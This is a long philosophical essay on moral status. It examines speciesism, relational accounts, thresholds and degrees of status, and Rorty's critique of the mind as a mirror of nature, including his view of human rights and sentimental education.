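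McMahan doubts that the child has suffered a misfortune. He thinks we should judge how well her life is going by what is possible given her own nature, as we would with an animal. Grau, in *McMahan on Speciesism and Deprivation*, argues that McMahan's own theory allows comparisons with her species. Even if Grau is right and the child was deprived, one could still ask why deprivation should raise her status.

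Shelly Kagan makes a similar proposal, which he calls modal personism. On his view, the fact that a being could have been a person, meaning a being with the mental capacities typical of humans, counts towards its moral status. David DeGrazia objects that moral status is not compensation for narrowly failing to be a person. McMahan, in *On 'Modal Personism'*, argues that the view also covers fewer cases than one might hope, because Kagan restricts it to beings that once had the potential to become persons and have lost it. If he extended it to beings that still have that potential, it would have implausible implications about abortion.

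Matthew Liao thinks that something inside the individual, the genetic basis for moral agency, is enough for full moral status. Many humans who will never be moral agents have this basis, so his view includes far more people than one that required the ability to reason. It also includes almost all human embryos, which many people would find unacceptable.

A soul would be a simpler answer, if every human had one and no animal did. It would be intrinsic, so McMahan could accept it as the right sort of property. But he asks when souls first appeared during evolution, and what happens to an embryo's soul when the embryo splits into identical twins. He doesn't think anyone can answer these questions satisfactorily.

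### Being one of us

Other replies appeal to a relationship between humans. T. M. Scanlon thinks that being "of human born" gives us a strong reason to give someone the same status as other humans, whatever their abilities. This is easier to understand than the appeal to kinds, because most of us already accept that family ties matter. But a reason based on a family tie applies only to members of the family, so it would not give a Martian visitor any reason to spare the child. McMahan concludes that the tie would not confer moral status.

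McMahan also doubts that sharing a species is much like being a parent. In his view, it is a biological relation like sharing a kingdom or a race. Humans share a kingdom with sponges, which nobody thinks is important, and many people now regard shared race as a bad basis for loyalty. One could reply that loyalty among humans does good by protecting those who can't protect themselves. McMahan thinks it does more harm than good overall, because it makes people careless about the far larger number of animals.

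For Stephen Mulhall, "human being" is more than a biological term. To see someone as a human being is to see her as a fellow creature, who shares a life with us or would have if not for a misfortune that could have been ours. McMahan objects that some animals share our lives more fully than some humans can. He quotes a memoir by George Pitcher about two stray dogs that Pitcher and his partner adopted and came to regard as their surrogate children. If Mulhall means instead that disabled people share our life simply because we recognise them as fellow creatures, then their status depends on our practice. In the fairly recent past, most societies hid many disabled people away in dismal institutions. It would follow that they mattered less then, which is very hard to believe.

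Bauer and Svolba think a social contract can do better. They imagine people agreeing on a set of rights without knowing what place in society they will occupy. These people would have an interest in protecting anyone in whom they can recognise themselves. A pharaoh can think he might have been born a slave, and most of us can think we might have been born with a severe disability. Bauer and Svolba don't believe anyone can recognise himself in a cat this way. If they are right, the relevant difference is a relation to the people making the contract, and the third line of the overlap argument is false.

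Cora Diamond objects to the whole procedure. She thinks being human plays a very different role in moral thought from sentience or rationality, and she scorns arguments that compare disabled people with animals one capacity at a time. Her view need not break the consistency rule, since a disabled child is human and a dog is not. She and McMahan disagree about whether that difference needs further justification. Supervenience is compatible with both views, so it can't settle the disagreement.

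### Two cats

Delon accepts supervenience and agrees that capacities matter a great deal. He disputes the assumption that *only* intrinsic properties matter to moral status, which he calls intrinsicalism. He complains that moral individualists argue that particular relations, such as race or species, are irrelevant, but never defend the general assumption. Other relations could still matter even if those don't.

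To show that nothing in supervenience excludes relations, he gives a version that includes them. Let I(x) be x's intrinsic non-moral properties, and suppose that R is the only relation that matters:

If I(*x*) = I(*y*) and S(*x*) ≠ S(*y*), then *x* and *y* differ in R

Two cats from the same litter have exactly the same capacities. A woman has taken one in and keeps her in a fourth-floor flat. The other lives behind a fish market and feeds herself. If the woman goes on holiday for a fortnight without leaving food for either cat, she wrongs the cat in the flat but not the one at the market.

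McMahan could accept this, since the woman's special duty is agent-relative. Delon needs to show that relations can also give reasons to other people. He appeals partly to vulnerability, which depends on a creature's surroundings, whereas an exact copy of a fragile vase would be just as fragile anywhere. The cat in the flat is in danger of starving because the door is shut, while her sister, with the same body and appetite, is not. A neighbour who hears the cat in the flat crying has a reason to help, and he owes this help to her. Delon also argues that relationships of care give everyone some reason to let carers look after those who depend on them, and to object when carers fail to.

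But the neighbour's reason may not be as relational as Delon suggests. McMahan could say that any starving cat gives any passer-by a reason to help, because she can suffer. The shut door would explain why this cat needs help today, and both cats would have the same status. Delon, though, thinks that a thing's status *consists in* the obligations that people have towards it, so if everyone has an obligation to one cat that they don't have to the other, the two cats differ in status. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what to call "status". McMahan's use of the word makes it easier to say that the two cats matter equally, while Delon's makes it easier to say everything that people owe to each.

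McMahan's distinction between agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons is also disputed. Bell (2023) argues in *Against Moral Individualism* that neither of the main ways of drawing it prevents relational properties from giving agent-neutral reasons. If she is right, a moral individualist cannot dismiss a relation as irrelevant to status just by calling the reasons it gives agent-relative.

Allowing relations to count has its dangers. Lori Gruen, whom Delon quotes, warns that people have often used relational properties to exclude outsiders. "Pest" is a relational property, and it has been very bad for mice. Delon replies that partiality has to be reasonable, so that disgust or convenience is not enough to lower a mouse's status. But this means that he needs a view about which relations are relevant, just as Singer and Regan need one about capacities. (His relations are still properties of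 the cat, so he does not go as far as Coeckelbergh.)

### A physical copy of a person

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, supervenience is roughly the idea that if you duplicate the base, you duplicate whatever supervenes on it. We can use this idea to test the claim that moral status must fit *physical* reality. Suppose a machine makes an atom-for-atom copy of a woman called Ana while she is asleep. Must the copy have the same moral status as Ana?

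The copy will differ from Ana in some respects, such as having no mother or mortgage. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an exact forgery of a painting must have the same arrangement of colours and shapes as the original, but need not share properties that depend on more than its physical make-up, such as who painted it. These differences matter if relations can affect moral status. On Kittay's view, Ana could claim full status as somebody's child. The copy could not, although she might have some other claim to it.

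If we leave relations aside, the answer depends on whether the physical facts about Ana fix what she can feel and think. Many philosophers think they do, in which case the copy would have the same mental capacities as Ana. Supervenience is transitive, so if status supervenes on mental capacities, and mental capacities supervene on physical properties, then status supervenes on physical properties too. The copy would then have to share Ana's status.

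Other philosophers think that experience is something beyond the physical facts. If so, there could be a copy that was physically just like Ana but felt nothing, like the zombies in Danaher's example. If moral status requires consciousness, this copy would have no moral status. Moral status would then not supervene on physical properties, but it would still supervene on non-moral properties, because being conscious is a non-moral property and only Ana would have it. The same would be true if Ana had a soul that the machine couldn't copy.

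Someone who believes that such a zombie is possible need not expect the machine to produce one. She might think that, by a law of nature, any brain like Ana's is conscious. A zombie could then exist only in a world with different laws, and the machine's copy would be as conscious as Ana. If the copy woke up shivering and asked for a blanket, a philosopher who held this view would have the same reason as anyone else to bring her one.

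## Status in proportion to properties: degrees and thresholds

Supervenience applies to beings with exactly the same properties, but most beings differ. A mouse, a chimpanzee and a woman can all learn and remember, but not equally well, and supervenience leaves open how much their moral status should differ. On the proportional reading of fit, which takes the word "ratio" literally, a being with twice as much of the relevant property has twice the status.

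Many philosophers accept this answer only up to a point. Lovering (2004), in *Mary Anne Warren on “Full” Moral Status*, sets out their view as the Principle of Full Moral Status. On this principle, a thing's status rises in proportion to its morally relevant properties until these reach a threshold. Further increases in the properties do not raise its status. Every being at or above the threshold has full moral status, so killing one is as wrong as killing another, other things being equal.

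### A worked example

Suppose someone could measure the relevant property, P, in units, and that 10 units were enough for full status, which we can write as 1. (The units and the threshold are invented.) The principle then becomes:

S(*x*) = min(P(*x*) / 10, 1)

Here "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. The table compares this rule with pure proportion, which has no upper limit, and with a single step, which gives a being either full status or none.

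| Units of P | Pure proportion | Single step | Proportion up to a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 9.9 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |

Under pure proportion, the being with 25 units has two and a half times the status of the being with 10. If P is the ability to reason and both beings are adult humans, the better reasoner matters two and a half times as much. The single step avoids this, but it gives no status to the being with 9.9 units and full status to the being with 10, although they hardly differ.

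Warren's principle gives almost the same status to beings with 9.9 and 10 units, and exactly the same status to beings with 10 and 25, so it seems to solve both problems. But status is proportional to properties only up to 10 units, so a tenth of a unit affects status below that point even though the fifteen units between 10 and 25 do not. The results also depend heavily on where the threshold is. If it were at 20 units, the being with 10 would have only half of full status and would no longer be equal to the being with 25.

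If humans rank above other animals because they have greater mental capacities, it seems that humans with greater capacities should rank above other humans. In *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, Arneson (1999) calls this the Singer Problem, because Singer pointed it out. Arneson compares a threshold to a rule that tall beings matter more and that everyone over six feet is a first-class citizen. The rule is coherent, but if height matters, one would expect someone who is six foot six to outrank someone just over six feet.

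Warren has two main arguments for her principle. One is that it explains many people's belief that we have stronger obligations to a chimpanzee than to a mouse, and stronger ones still to a human, but equal obligations to any two normal adult humans. The other is the practical argument that few people could hope to live well without the rights that full status brings.

Lovering objects that the practical argument conflicts with Warren's own definition of moral status, which requires a being to matter for its own sake. He adds that a racist could argue in the same way for giving full status only to white people, by claiming that this would help white people flourish. Warren could reply that practical aims may never override a status that someone has because of her own capacities. But Warren relies partly on practical considerations to give infants full status, so even with this reply, the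 racist could still favour white infants.

Lovering objects to the argument from common beliefs by imagining a "quasigod", a natural being whose morally relevant properties are millions of times greater than those of an alien much like an adult human. The principle implies that if one of the two must die or suffer, we should toss a coin to decide which. Lovering finds this implication very hard to believe, both in this case and when the two are adult humans who differ only in how well they reason.

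The quasigod case is less damaging than it looks, because the quasigod's death might destroy far more of value than the alien's would, and that could be a reason to save it even if the two had equal status. Tossing a coin would seem much less strange if we were deciding which of them should have an equally painful toothache. In the case of the two humans, most people would be shocked if a doctor gave the last ventilator to one of them because she was better at logic.

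### What a degree of status could be

It isn't obvious what it would mean for a being to have a moral status of 0.4. Timmer (2023), in *On the Idea of Degrees of Moral Status*, distinguishes two ways to understand a higher degree. People could have a weightier reason to protect the same interests, or they could have reason to protect more rights and interests.

If degrees of status are weights, they are easy to interpret. Suppose a rat has a status of 0.4 and a child has a status of 1. The rat's toothache would then have to be more than two and a half times as bad as the child's before we should treat the rat first. Kagan holds a view of this sort. Lloyd (2021), in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, describes it as the view that a harm to a typical human is morally worse than an equally severe harm to a lower animal. Singer disagrees, because he thinks equal interests count equally.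 Arneson points out that on Singer's view we should presumably spare the rat if its toothache would be even slightly worse than the child's.

Greater weight can take several forms. Reasons to protect the child might defeat reasons to protect the rat however much the rat stood to lose. The child's reasons might instead prevail only when the interests at stake are similar, so that a minor harm to the child could be justified if it prevented a major harm to the rat. Or the child might have rights that nobody may override for the greater good, in which case we shouldn't weigh the rat's interests against them. A figure such as 0.4 makes sense only for the second form, where a large enough interest of the rat's can outweigh the child's.

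Giving moral status a number makes much less sense if degrees of status concern which rights and interests a being has. Someone with four rights out of a possible ten does not have 0.4 of full status, since a right not to be tortured and a right to vote shouldn't count equally. Two beings may also have different rights without either having more. Timmer suggests, without committing himself, that adults might have a right to run their own lives that children lack, while children have a right to unstructured play that adults lack. These rights might all deserve equal protection, in which case it would be odd to say that either group had the higher status.

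The two kinds of degree can rank two beings in opposite orders. One being might have more rights than another even though the reasons to protect its rights are weaker. Timmer concludes that there may be no single ranking of beings by moral status. If so, the left-hand side of the proportion, S(*a*)/S(*b*), need not have a value.

### Range properties

In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls (1999) thinks that equality can rest on a natural capacity even though people have different amounts of it. He illustrates this with a circle. Some points inside it are nearer the centre than others, but all are equally inside. Rawls calls being inside the circle a "range property" because a point's position can vary within a range without affecting whether it has the property.

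For Rawls, the relevant range property is moral personality, the capacity to have, to at least a minimum degree, a conception of one's own good and a sense of justice. Anyone who reaches the minimum is owed equal justice. A greater sense of justice is a talent like any other. It might qualify someone to be a judge, with whatever salary the job should carry, but it doesn't entitle her to more liberty than anyone else.

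Arneson agrees that these capacities are relevant but thinks Rawls has merely stipulated that differences above the minimum don't matter. Some people are more committed to acting fairly than others, and some are better at working out what fairness requires. A point's distance from the centre is as real as the fact that it lies inside the circle, so we need a reason to care about its being inside and ignore the distance. Floris (2023), in *Contingency arbitrariness and the basis of moral equality*, notes that philosophers call this the variations objection.

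Rawls offers a partial reason, reciprocity: "Those who can give justice are owed justice." People who can keep to fair terms have done all that the terms require, just as a tenant who pays her rent in full isn't owed a longer lease than her neighbour just because she could have afforded a larger flat. Rawls also suspects that people who worry about variations in the capacity for justice are assuming that morality tells us to maximise something, such as total satisfaction. If it did, it might be best to give more rights to people who would produce or enjoy more. His own theory doesn't make that assumption. He admits, though, that he hasn't strictly argued for this basis of equality, only offered it as a natural way to complete the theory.

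This defence helps Rawls more than Warren. Rawls says only that moral personality is sufficient for equal justice, and he doesn't claim that beings below the minimum have status in proportion to how close they come to it. Warren's principle makes differences in capacity count up to the threshold, so it is puzzling that they then stop counting. An appeal to reciprocity might explain why everyone above the threshold is equal, but it wouldn't explain why status rises with capacity below it.

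Some philosophers also defend the range property by arguing that respecting people includes refusing to grade their basic capacities once these pass a minimum. This is somewhat plausible, since it is insulting to have one's reasoning tested before being allowed to vote. But a reason not to measure differences in capacity concerns how we should treat people, and those differences might still affect their status. These philosophers also need to explain why only beings above the minimum are owed this kind of respect.

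Christiano (2014) is left with two possible answers, neither of which entirely satisfies him. On the first, differences in rationality bring some differences in status, but status remains equal in another respect. On the second, differences above the threshold count as differences in natural talent, which require redistribution but do not affect status. He leans towards the second, which is close to Rawls's answer.

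### Drawing the line

Even if differences above the threshold don't matter, one can ask why the threshold is at 10 units and not at 9.9. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* calls this the arbitrariness objection and distinguishes it from the variations objection. It is most serious if there is only one threshold, because a tenth of a unit can then determine whether a being has any moral status.

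The usual reply is that the threshold is vague, like the line between short and tall people, and that vagueness is not a problem. For example, beings below 8 units might clearly lack full status and beings above 12 clearly have it, with no definite answer in between. The paper objects that this only moves the problem, because we can ask why the unclear cases begin at 8 units and not at 7.9. It also argues that vagueness is tolerable when a parent tells a child to play outside until dark, but not when so much depends on which side of the line a being falls.

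A defender of vagueness could deny that the unclear cases begin at any exact point. Nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose before it becomes unclear whether he is bald, and it would be a mistake to look for the number. The objection about the stakes is harder to answer. If one being may be killed for a modest benefit to others and another may not, it isn't enough to say that the difference between them is slightly vague.

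McMahan proposes an intermediate status for beings near the line. Ebert (2018) argues in *Mental-Threshold Egalitarianism* that this fails to solve the problem, and it does seem to replace one line with two. He concludes that equality needs a property that a being either has or lacks, with no threshold. He tentatively suggests the capacity for phenomenal consciousness, the capacity to have any experience at all.

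Having a sharp boundary doesn't make a property important. Harry Frankfurt proposed that persons differ from other creatures in wanting some of their desires, and not others, to move them to act. Arneson imagines two kinds of deer that differ only in that one of them, when in heat, briefly recoils from its own desire to graze. That deer has the kind of desire Frankfurt describes, but it hardly deserves a special set of rights. Arneson also imagines a creature that once every ten years sets itself the goal of eating lunch. It can set goals, but few people would call it our equal.

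Consciousness is a better candidate, because it is hard to think of anything more important to a being than whether it has experiences. However, a property that seems all-or-nothing may depend on others that come in degrees. Autonomy, for instance, depends on memory and understanding, and *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* argues that we have no principled account of how much of these a being needs to have any autonomy at all. Natural laws explain why water freezes at a particular temperature, and a convention can fix the pass mark in an exam, but neither settles where autonomy begins. The paper allows that consciousness might be different, since it might arise only when simpler capacities combine in certain ways. Even so, Ebert's suggestion makes it hard to rank humans above animals, because mice, if they are conscious, would have full moral status too.

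### Equal persons and superior persons

*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* finds no way to avoid arbitrary thresholds, so it proposes making them matter less. On its "moderate discontinuity view", beings just above a threshold have at most a moderately higher status than beings just below it. The view also holds that if two beings on opposite sides differ greatly in status, this must be mainly because of how far they are from the threshold.

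The paper illustrates this with its own scale, with the threshold at 5. A dolphin is at 4, a three-year-old child at 6 and an unimpaired adult at 10. On the view the paper rejects, the dolphin has a status of 4, while the child and the adult both have 10. The child's interests would then count for far more than the dolphin's, though nobody can give a principled reason for putting the threshold at 5 rather than 4 or 6. On one version of the moderate view, status rises to 5 at the threshold and then stays level, which has the same shape as Warren's principle. On other versions, status jumps slightly at the threshold or keeps rising above it.

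The argument against human superiority is then short. If all persons are equal, the adult has the same status as the child. The child's status is at most moderately higher than the dolphin's, so the adult's is too. Anyone who puts the adult far above the dolphin must also put her far above the child, which hardly anyone would accept. The paper concludes that we cannot combine the equality of persons with their superiority over animals, and that we should give up the superiority.

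A voting age of 18 is an arbitrary line that makes the difference between one vote and none, but a country needs some fixed age, and nearly every seventeen-year-old will soon reach it. A dolphin will never become a person, so the voting age does little to justify a large gap in moral status.

The argument does not show that superiority is always impossible, though. Suppose a mouse is at 1 on the paper's scale. On the version where status levels off at 5, every person has five times the mouse's status, and all persons are still equal. The two claims allow this because the mouse is far below the threshold. They do rule out combining equality among persons with great superiority over the animals *nearest* to them, such as dolphins and apes. That would still matter a good deal in practice. The paper infers, for example, that people may not harm these animals for entertainment or for modest medical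 improvements.

The argument also depends on some animals and some persons being close to the threshold. If every person were at 9 or above and every animal at 1 or below, a steep rise in status between those points could make persons equal to one another and far superior to animals. Such a gap is unlikely because the capacities of humans and animals overlap.

### One scale or several

All of these rules assume that we can place different beings on a single scale, but they need different kinds of scale. A rule with a single step needs only an order, so that we can tell who is above the line. The moderate view also needs distances, since a great difference in status has to reflect a great distance from the threshold. Proportion needs a true zero. A day at 20 degrees Celsius isn't twice as warm as a day at 10, because zero on that scale is just the point where water freezes. To say that a chimpanzee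 has twice as much of P as a mouse, we need to know what it is to have none of P and what counts as a unit.

Even a single capacity can vary in several ways. Lovering mentions that consciousness can vary in how many things a being is aware of at once, how intense its experiences are, and how deeply it understands what it is aware of. A wine expert and a novice may drink from the same bottle and have different experiences because the expert understands more of what she tastes.

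Suppose, again with invented figures, that one animal scores 8 for the number of things it is aware of and 2 for intensity, while another scores 3 and 6. If both scores count equally, the first animal averages 5 and the second 4.5. If intensity counts for 70 per cent, the first averages 3.8 and the second 5.1. With a threshold at 5, the choice of weights determines which animal reaches it, although neither animal has changed.

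One could conclude that there is no common scale, and a dog's interest in sniffing and a child's interest in jigsaw puzzles are just different. This would undermine the comparison between the dolphin and the three-year-old, since neither would be just above or just below the other. But it wouldn't help someone who believes that humans are superior because of their minds. As Arneson points out, if nobody can compare the abilities of humans and animals, then human abilities are different but not greater.

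Arneson also considers whether the difficulty of measuring people's capacities could explain human equality. People are bad at judging each other's capacities and are often prejudiced, so it makes sense for the law to treat everyone alike. He doubts that this is all people mean when they say that humans are equal. Someone may know that she is less intelligent than her sister and still think that her right to live as she chooses counts just as much.

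Better measurement would help with some of these problems. With it, we could find out how many things an animal can attend to at once, and perhaps one day how intense its pain is. But measurement cannot settle how much attention should count compared with intensity, because that depends on which matters more morally. Anyone who fits a status to an animal's "amount" of consciousness has therefore already made a moral judgement in working out the amount.

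## Moral status claims as a mirror of nature, and Rorty's case against the picture

A mirror reflects whatever is in front of it, and people have to judge which parts matter. So if people make a moral judgement in working out how much consciousness an animal has, their conclusion can't simply reflect the animal. Richard Rorty thought that philosophers should stop treating any knowledge as a reflection. In *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979), he argues that comparing the mind to a mirror has misled modern philosophers, and he applies this to the creatures people care about in a short passage about koalas.

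### The mind as a mirror

On the picture Rorty attacks, the mind represents the world, and a person knows something when her representations are accurate. A woman knows that there is a fox in her garden, for example, if something in her mind matches the fox. Because the mind, like a mirror, can distort what it reflects, philosophers have the special job of inspecting it and telling everyone else which representations to trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Rorty* (2001) treats *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* as the centrepiece of his critique of modern philosophy, whose problems he traced to its "governing metaphors" of mind and knowledge.

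Rorty thinks the picture confuses what causes a belief with what justifies it. Light from the fox reaches the woman's eyes and causes her to believe that a fox is there, but a stray dog in poor light might have caused the same belief. To justify it, she has to give reasons, such as that the animal had a bushy tail and that she was wearing her glasses. Huetter (2023) notes that Rorty presents the history of this subject as a transition from "knowledge of" to "knowledge that". Knowledge *of* a fox is a relation between a person and a thing, so it is easier to imagine as a reflection than knowledge *that* there is a fox in the garden, which one defends with other beliefs.

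Rorty takes much of this from Wilfrid Sellars, an American philosopher who attacked the "Myth of the Given", the idea that bare experience can justify beliefs before a person has any concepts. A child and a photoelectric cell can both pick out red objects. But to know what *sort* of thing red is, one must be able to connect it with other concepts, such as colour and blue, and to defend claims about it. Someone blind from birth can do this without having seen red. Rorty concludes that learning a language lets a child join a community whose members give each other reasons, rather than lighting something up inside the child.

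There can still be a fox on this view. According to Huetter, Rorty accepted a version of the claim that the world is independent of our thoughts and descriptions. He denied that anyone can step outside all descriptions to check whether a belief matches the world. If the woman doubts that she saw a fox, she can look again or ask her neighbour, but either way she only gets another belief.

Tartaglia's essay *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature*, named after Rorty's book, argues that Rorty goes too far. Rorty concludes that there is no objective truth, because people can endlessly redescribe the world, and Tartaglia thinks this conclusion undermines the strategy that led to it. If no description is more accurate than another, Rorty's unflattering description of modern philosophy is no more accurate than a flattering one. Rorty could reply that he is recommending that philosophers drop an unhelpful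 way of talking, without claiming to have a more accurate one. This reply may be consistent, but it leaves anyone who finds the mirror picture helpful in thinking about moral status free to keep it.

### Ascribing as acknowledging

In 2023 Coeckelbergh set out what the mirror picture implies about moral status, in order to argue against the picture. People who say that animals deserve consideration if they can suffer usually mean this as a description, which can be true or false. They mean it to hold for every such animal in every situation, so it covers a pig on a farm as well as a pet pig. They also think its truth doesn't depend on who is speaking. On this view, a cat has its moral status whether or not humans ascribe it. Strictly speaking, "ascription" is the wrong word, because it suggests that people give the cat something, when they only acknowledge what it already had.

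One can accept some of these claims without the others. If Delon is right about relations, for example, a cat's moral status could vary with her situation and still be independent of anyone's opinion. A true description can also depend on human agreement. "A bishop moves diagonally" is true only because people have agreed on the rules of chess. The claim that moral status exists before anyone recognises it is what makes the position a mirror view.

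Coeckelbergh connects this with Plato, who contrasted knowledge with opinion and distrusted rhetoric. If moral status is something to be known, then a moving speech about a cat can at best draw attention to facts that someone could have stated drily. Rorty also blames Plato and thinks it is a mistake to expect such facts to come first.

### Koalas and pigs

Sellars's view that awareness of anything requires concepts, and that concepts require language, might seem to imply that a baby who can't talk isn't aware of being in pain. Rorty answers that the baby simply has the pain, and that it feels the same to him before and after he learns to talk. Until then, he lacks only the ability to say what sort of thing pain is.

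Rorty thinks our moral prohibitions against hurting babies and certain animals express "a sense of community based on the imagined possibility of conversation". In his view, attributing feelings to a koala is "little more than a reminder" of these prohibitions.

Rorty imagines a koala writhing about. He says that only philosophers of mind care whether pain feels the same to koalas as it does to us, but we all care about the koala. He doesn't mean that the koala's pain is just its behaviour, but that the writhing does more to help us imagine the koala asking for help than whatever is going on inside it does. According to Rorty, we calmly send pigs to slaughter but form societies to protect koalas, even though pigs do much better on intelligence tests, because pigs don't writhe in quite the right way and their faces are the wrong shape for the expressions that go with conversation.

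Someone might object that we ought to find out what pigs and koalas feel and then apply the same principle to both. Rorty thinks this objection comes from a Platonic urge to base every moral sentiment on the recognition of an objective quality in its recipient. He thinks only this urge makes our treatment of koalas, white people or Martians look like a matter of principle. One can set out his argument as follows:

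1. To apply a principle such as "avoid causing pain" to a creature, people need facts about what it feels.
2. They cannot discover these facts independently of their sentiments towards it.
3. So these facts cannot give their sentiments an independent basis.
4. So people who treat a creature well are not responding to an objective quality that they have recognised in it.

### Does sympathy come before the facts?

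Suppose a researcher who dislikes crabs puts some in a tank with two shelters and gives them a small shock whenever they enter the left one. The next day, she counts how many use the right shelter. Then she repeats the experiment with crabs given an anaesthetic. She doesn't need to feel anything for the crabs to count them, and a colleague who loves crabs should get the same numbers.

Rorty could reply that the numbers aren't pain, and that the researcher has to see crabs as somewhat like herself to treat avoidance as a sign of pain. That is true, but she can see the likeness without feeling sympathy. A torturer knows that his victim is in pain, and he relies on it. If "sentiment" means concern for the creature, the torturer is a counterexample to the claim that people can't discover feelings without it. If it means only an ability to imagine what another creature feels, he is not a counterexample,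 but then the claim is compatible with the mirror view, because what someone imagines can be accurate or inaccurate.

Sentiment does affect which animals people study and how much evidence they ask for. If a dog yelps when it puts weight on a broken leg, hardly anyone wants further proof that the leg hurts, but many people would want much more proof for a crab. This is a serious problem, but researchers can reduce it by requiring the same evidence for both animals. In Rorty's own example, pigs score high on intelligence tests even though their faces don't move us. Intelligence isn't the same as feeling, but the example shows that people can learn about an animal's mind without first finding the animal appealing.

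A patient in surgery may be given a paralysing drug but too little anaesthetic. He doesn't writhe or grimace. If the surgeon later learns that he was awake, she will be horrified. Rorty could say that she can easily imagine him asking for help, since he can talk once the drug wears off. But she imagines this *because* she has learned what was going on inside him.

The blog Waggish, which admires Rorty's account of Sellars, makes a related objection to the koala passage. Vegetarians appeal to animals' pain at least as often as to their cuteness. This is a reason that others can question, so it belongs to the exchange of justifications that Rorty himself describes. Waggish thinks Rorty should have followed Sellars further. Sellars imagines a community that can talk only about things everyone can observe. One member, Jones, introduces talk of inner states as a theory to explain what people do,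 and people later learn to report such states in themselves. On this view, "the pig is in pain" is a hypothesis that explains why the pig is squealing, and there can be evidence against it, so it is more than a reminder not to hurt pigs. Similarly, a dentist who asks whether something hurts wants to know whether the injection has worked.

Even if nobody could notice a creature's pain without sympathy, the pain might still be there. A mother may wake at her baby's faint cry while a guest sleeps through it. Her love explains why she heard the cry, but the baby was hungry before she woke. Rorty has to agree about pain, since he thinks it feels the same to a child before and after he learns the word. So the second premise, even if true, doesn't support the conclusion that people are not responding to an objective quality, because sympathy might be how they recognise it.

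Rorty has a stronger case about why pain *matters*. The researcher could find out everything about how crabs feel and still see no reason to stop shocking them. A moral realist would say that she is missing a further fact, while Rorty would say that she doesn't regard crabs as part of her community. The koala passage doesn't refute the realist, but it offers another explanation of what the researcher lacks. That explanation has a problem, though, because imagined conversation is a poor guide to what matters. Many children talk at length to a teddy bear, and few adults can imagine a conversation with an octopus.

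### Personhood as a decision

Elsewhere in the book, Rorty claims that personhood is a matter of decision rather than knowledge. We treat a being as a person by accepting it into our fellowship, and we don't first have to detect an essence it shares with us. This fits how people behave. Parents don't test a newborn for rationality before they welcome her. It also explains why some disputes continue after everyone has agreed on the facts. Two doctors who agree about every scan of a permanently unconscious patient might still disagree about whether she is a person, and another scan wouldn't settle the question.

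But "a matter of decision" can mean different things. When a couple decide what to name their daughter, there is no name that she had all along. A jury also makes a decision, but if it convicts an innocent man, he is still innocent. Rorty needs personhood to be like the name. Parents welcome a newborn without testing her, but this doesn't show that personhood is like the name, since they might be right to welcome her because of what she is. The case of the two doctors is better evidence. A realist can insist that one of them is wrong, but it is fair to ask how either doctor could find out.

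### Can a whole community be wrong?

If personhood is like a name, it is hard to see how a community could be mistaken in denying it to someone. Suppose everyone with any power in a slave-owning society agrees that the people they enslave are not persons. On the mirror view, they are wrong in much the same way as people who all think the earth is flat. On Rorty's view, they have decided whom to include, and there seems to be no further fact for them to get wrong.

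One might reply that the society doesn't really agree, because the enslaved people live there too and would surely object. This is a good point about slavery, but it doesn't answer the objection when a community excludes those who cannot argue back, such as infants or people with severe cognitive disabilities.

Rorty could point out that people who exclude others usually have false beliefs about them, such as that they feel less pain or care less about their children. He can correct these ordinary factual mistakes without giving up his view. But a slave-owner might know exactly how much a mother would grieve and sell her child anyway. He has no false belief about her feelings to correct, and most people would think his knowledge makes the sale worse.

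Rorty can still condemn him by our own standards. In *Contingency, Irony, and Solidarity*, he says that cruelty is the worst thing people do, and selling the child is plainly cruel. He sees no need to add that the sale is wrong from a point of view outside every human community. This reply works fairly well for people looking back on slavery, but less well for the first person in power who objects to it at the time. She tells her neighbours that they are wrong about the people they enslave. If moral status were whatever the community accepted, her claim would be false until enough of her neighbours agreed with her.

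Rorty would say that she is offering a new description of the enslaved people and hoping that others will adopt it, not reporting what her community accepts. But she probably wouldn't describe herself this way, because she thinks her neighbours *already* owe these people better treatment. So she may want the owners to pay them for years of work as well as set them free.

Rorty could answer that when people widen their fellowship, they can include the dead. We now count the people whom earlier societies enslaved as some of us, so we can say that those societies wronged them. His critic will ask what would have happened if slavery had never ended and nobody had widened their fellowship. Rorty can say that this would have been terrible, because he is judging that imagined world by the standards he has now. The critic thinks it would have been wrong whatever standards anyone had. They both condemn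 slavery in the real world and the imagined one, but disagree about whether "wrong" needs any basis beyond the best standards people have found so far.

### Sad stories in place of human nature

Rorty returned to the exclusion of whole groups in *Human Rights, Rationality, and Sentimentality* (2010), which he first gave as a lecture in Oxford in 1993, during the war in Bosnia. He begins with the journalist David Rieff's report that to the Serbs "the Muslims are no longer human". A Serb guard had driven a van over Muslim prisoners who were lying in rows. Philosophers have traditionally replied that all human beings share some quality, such as reason, that gives them rights. Rorty thinks it is useless to say this to people like the guard, because they don't regard their victims as human in the sense that counts.

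Fernandes, in *Richard Rorty On Rights*, finds three main ideas in the lecture: that we cannot justify human rights, that reason is useless for promoting them, and that we should concentrate on sentimental education instead. One can accept the claim about promoting rights and reject the claim about justifying them. Similarly, a smoker may ignore every statistic about lung cancer and quit only when his brother falls ill, but the statistics were a good reason to quit all along.

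Rorty's argument against justification is more general. According to *Rorty and Human Rights*, he thinks that there are no morally relevant "transcultural facts", so the fact that someone is human cannot be the basis of her rights. He nevertheless wants to promote what the philosopher Eduardo Rabossi calls our "human rights culture". *Suffering, Sympathy, and Security* (2009) argues that Rorty fails to defend his claim about transcultural facts. His own remarks about pain suggest one difficulty. He says in *Contingency, Irony, and Solidarity* that pain is non-linguistic and connects us with animals that have no language. If so, whether someone is in pain doesn't depend on her culture. Rorty would have to say that pain becomes morally relevant only when people care about it, which raises again the case of the slave-owner who knows that the mother will grieve and doesn't care.

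Sentimental education consists mostly of stories. Eurozine's *Rorty and the democratic power of the novel* quotes Rorty as saying that people come to see others as "one of us" through detailed descriptions of what unfamiliar people are like. He thinks ethnographers, journalists, novelists and even comic-book makers do this better than theorists. If someone asks why she should care about a stranger, he might tell her a long, sad story about how the stranger's mother would grieve, rather than tell her that the stranger is rational. The story works by drawing attention to small similarities, such as both families cherishing their children.

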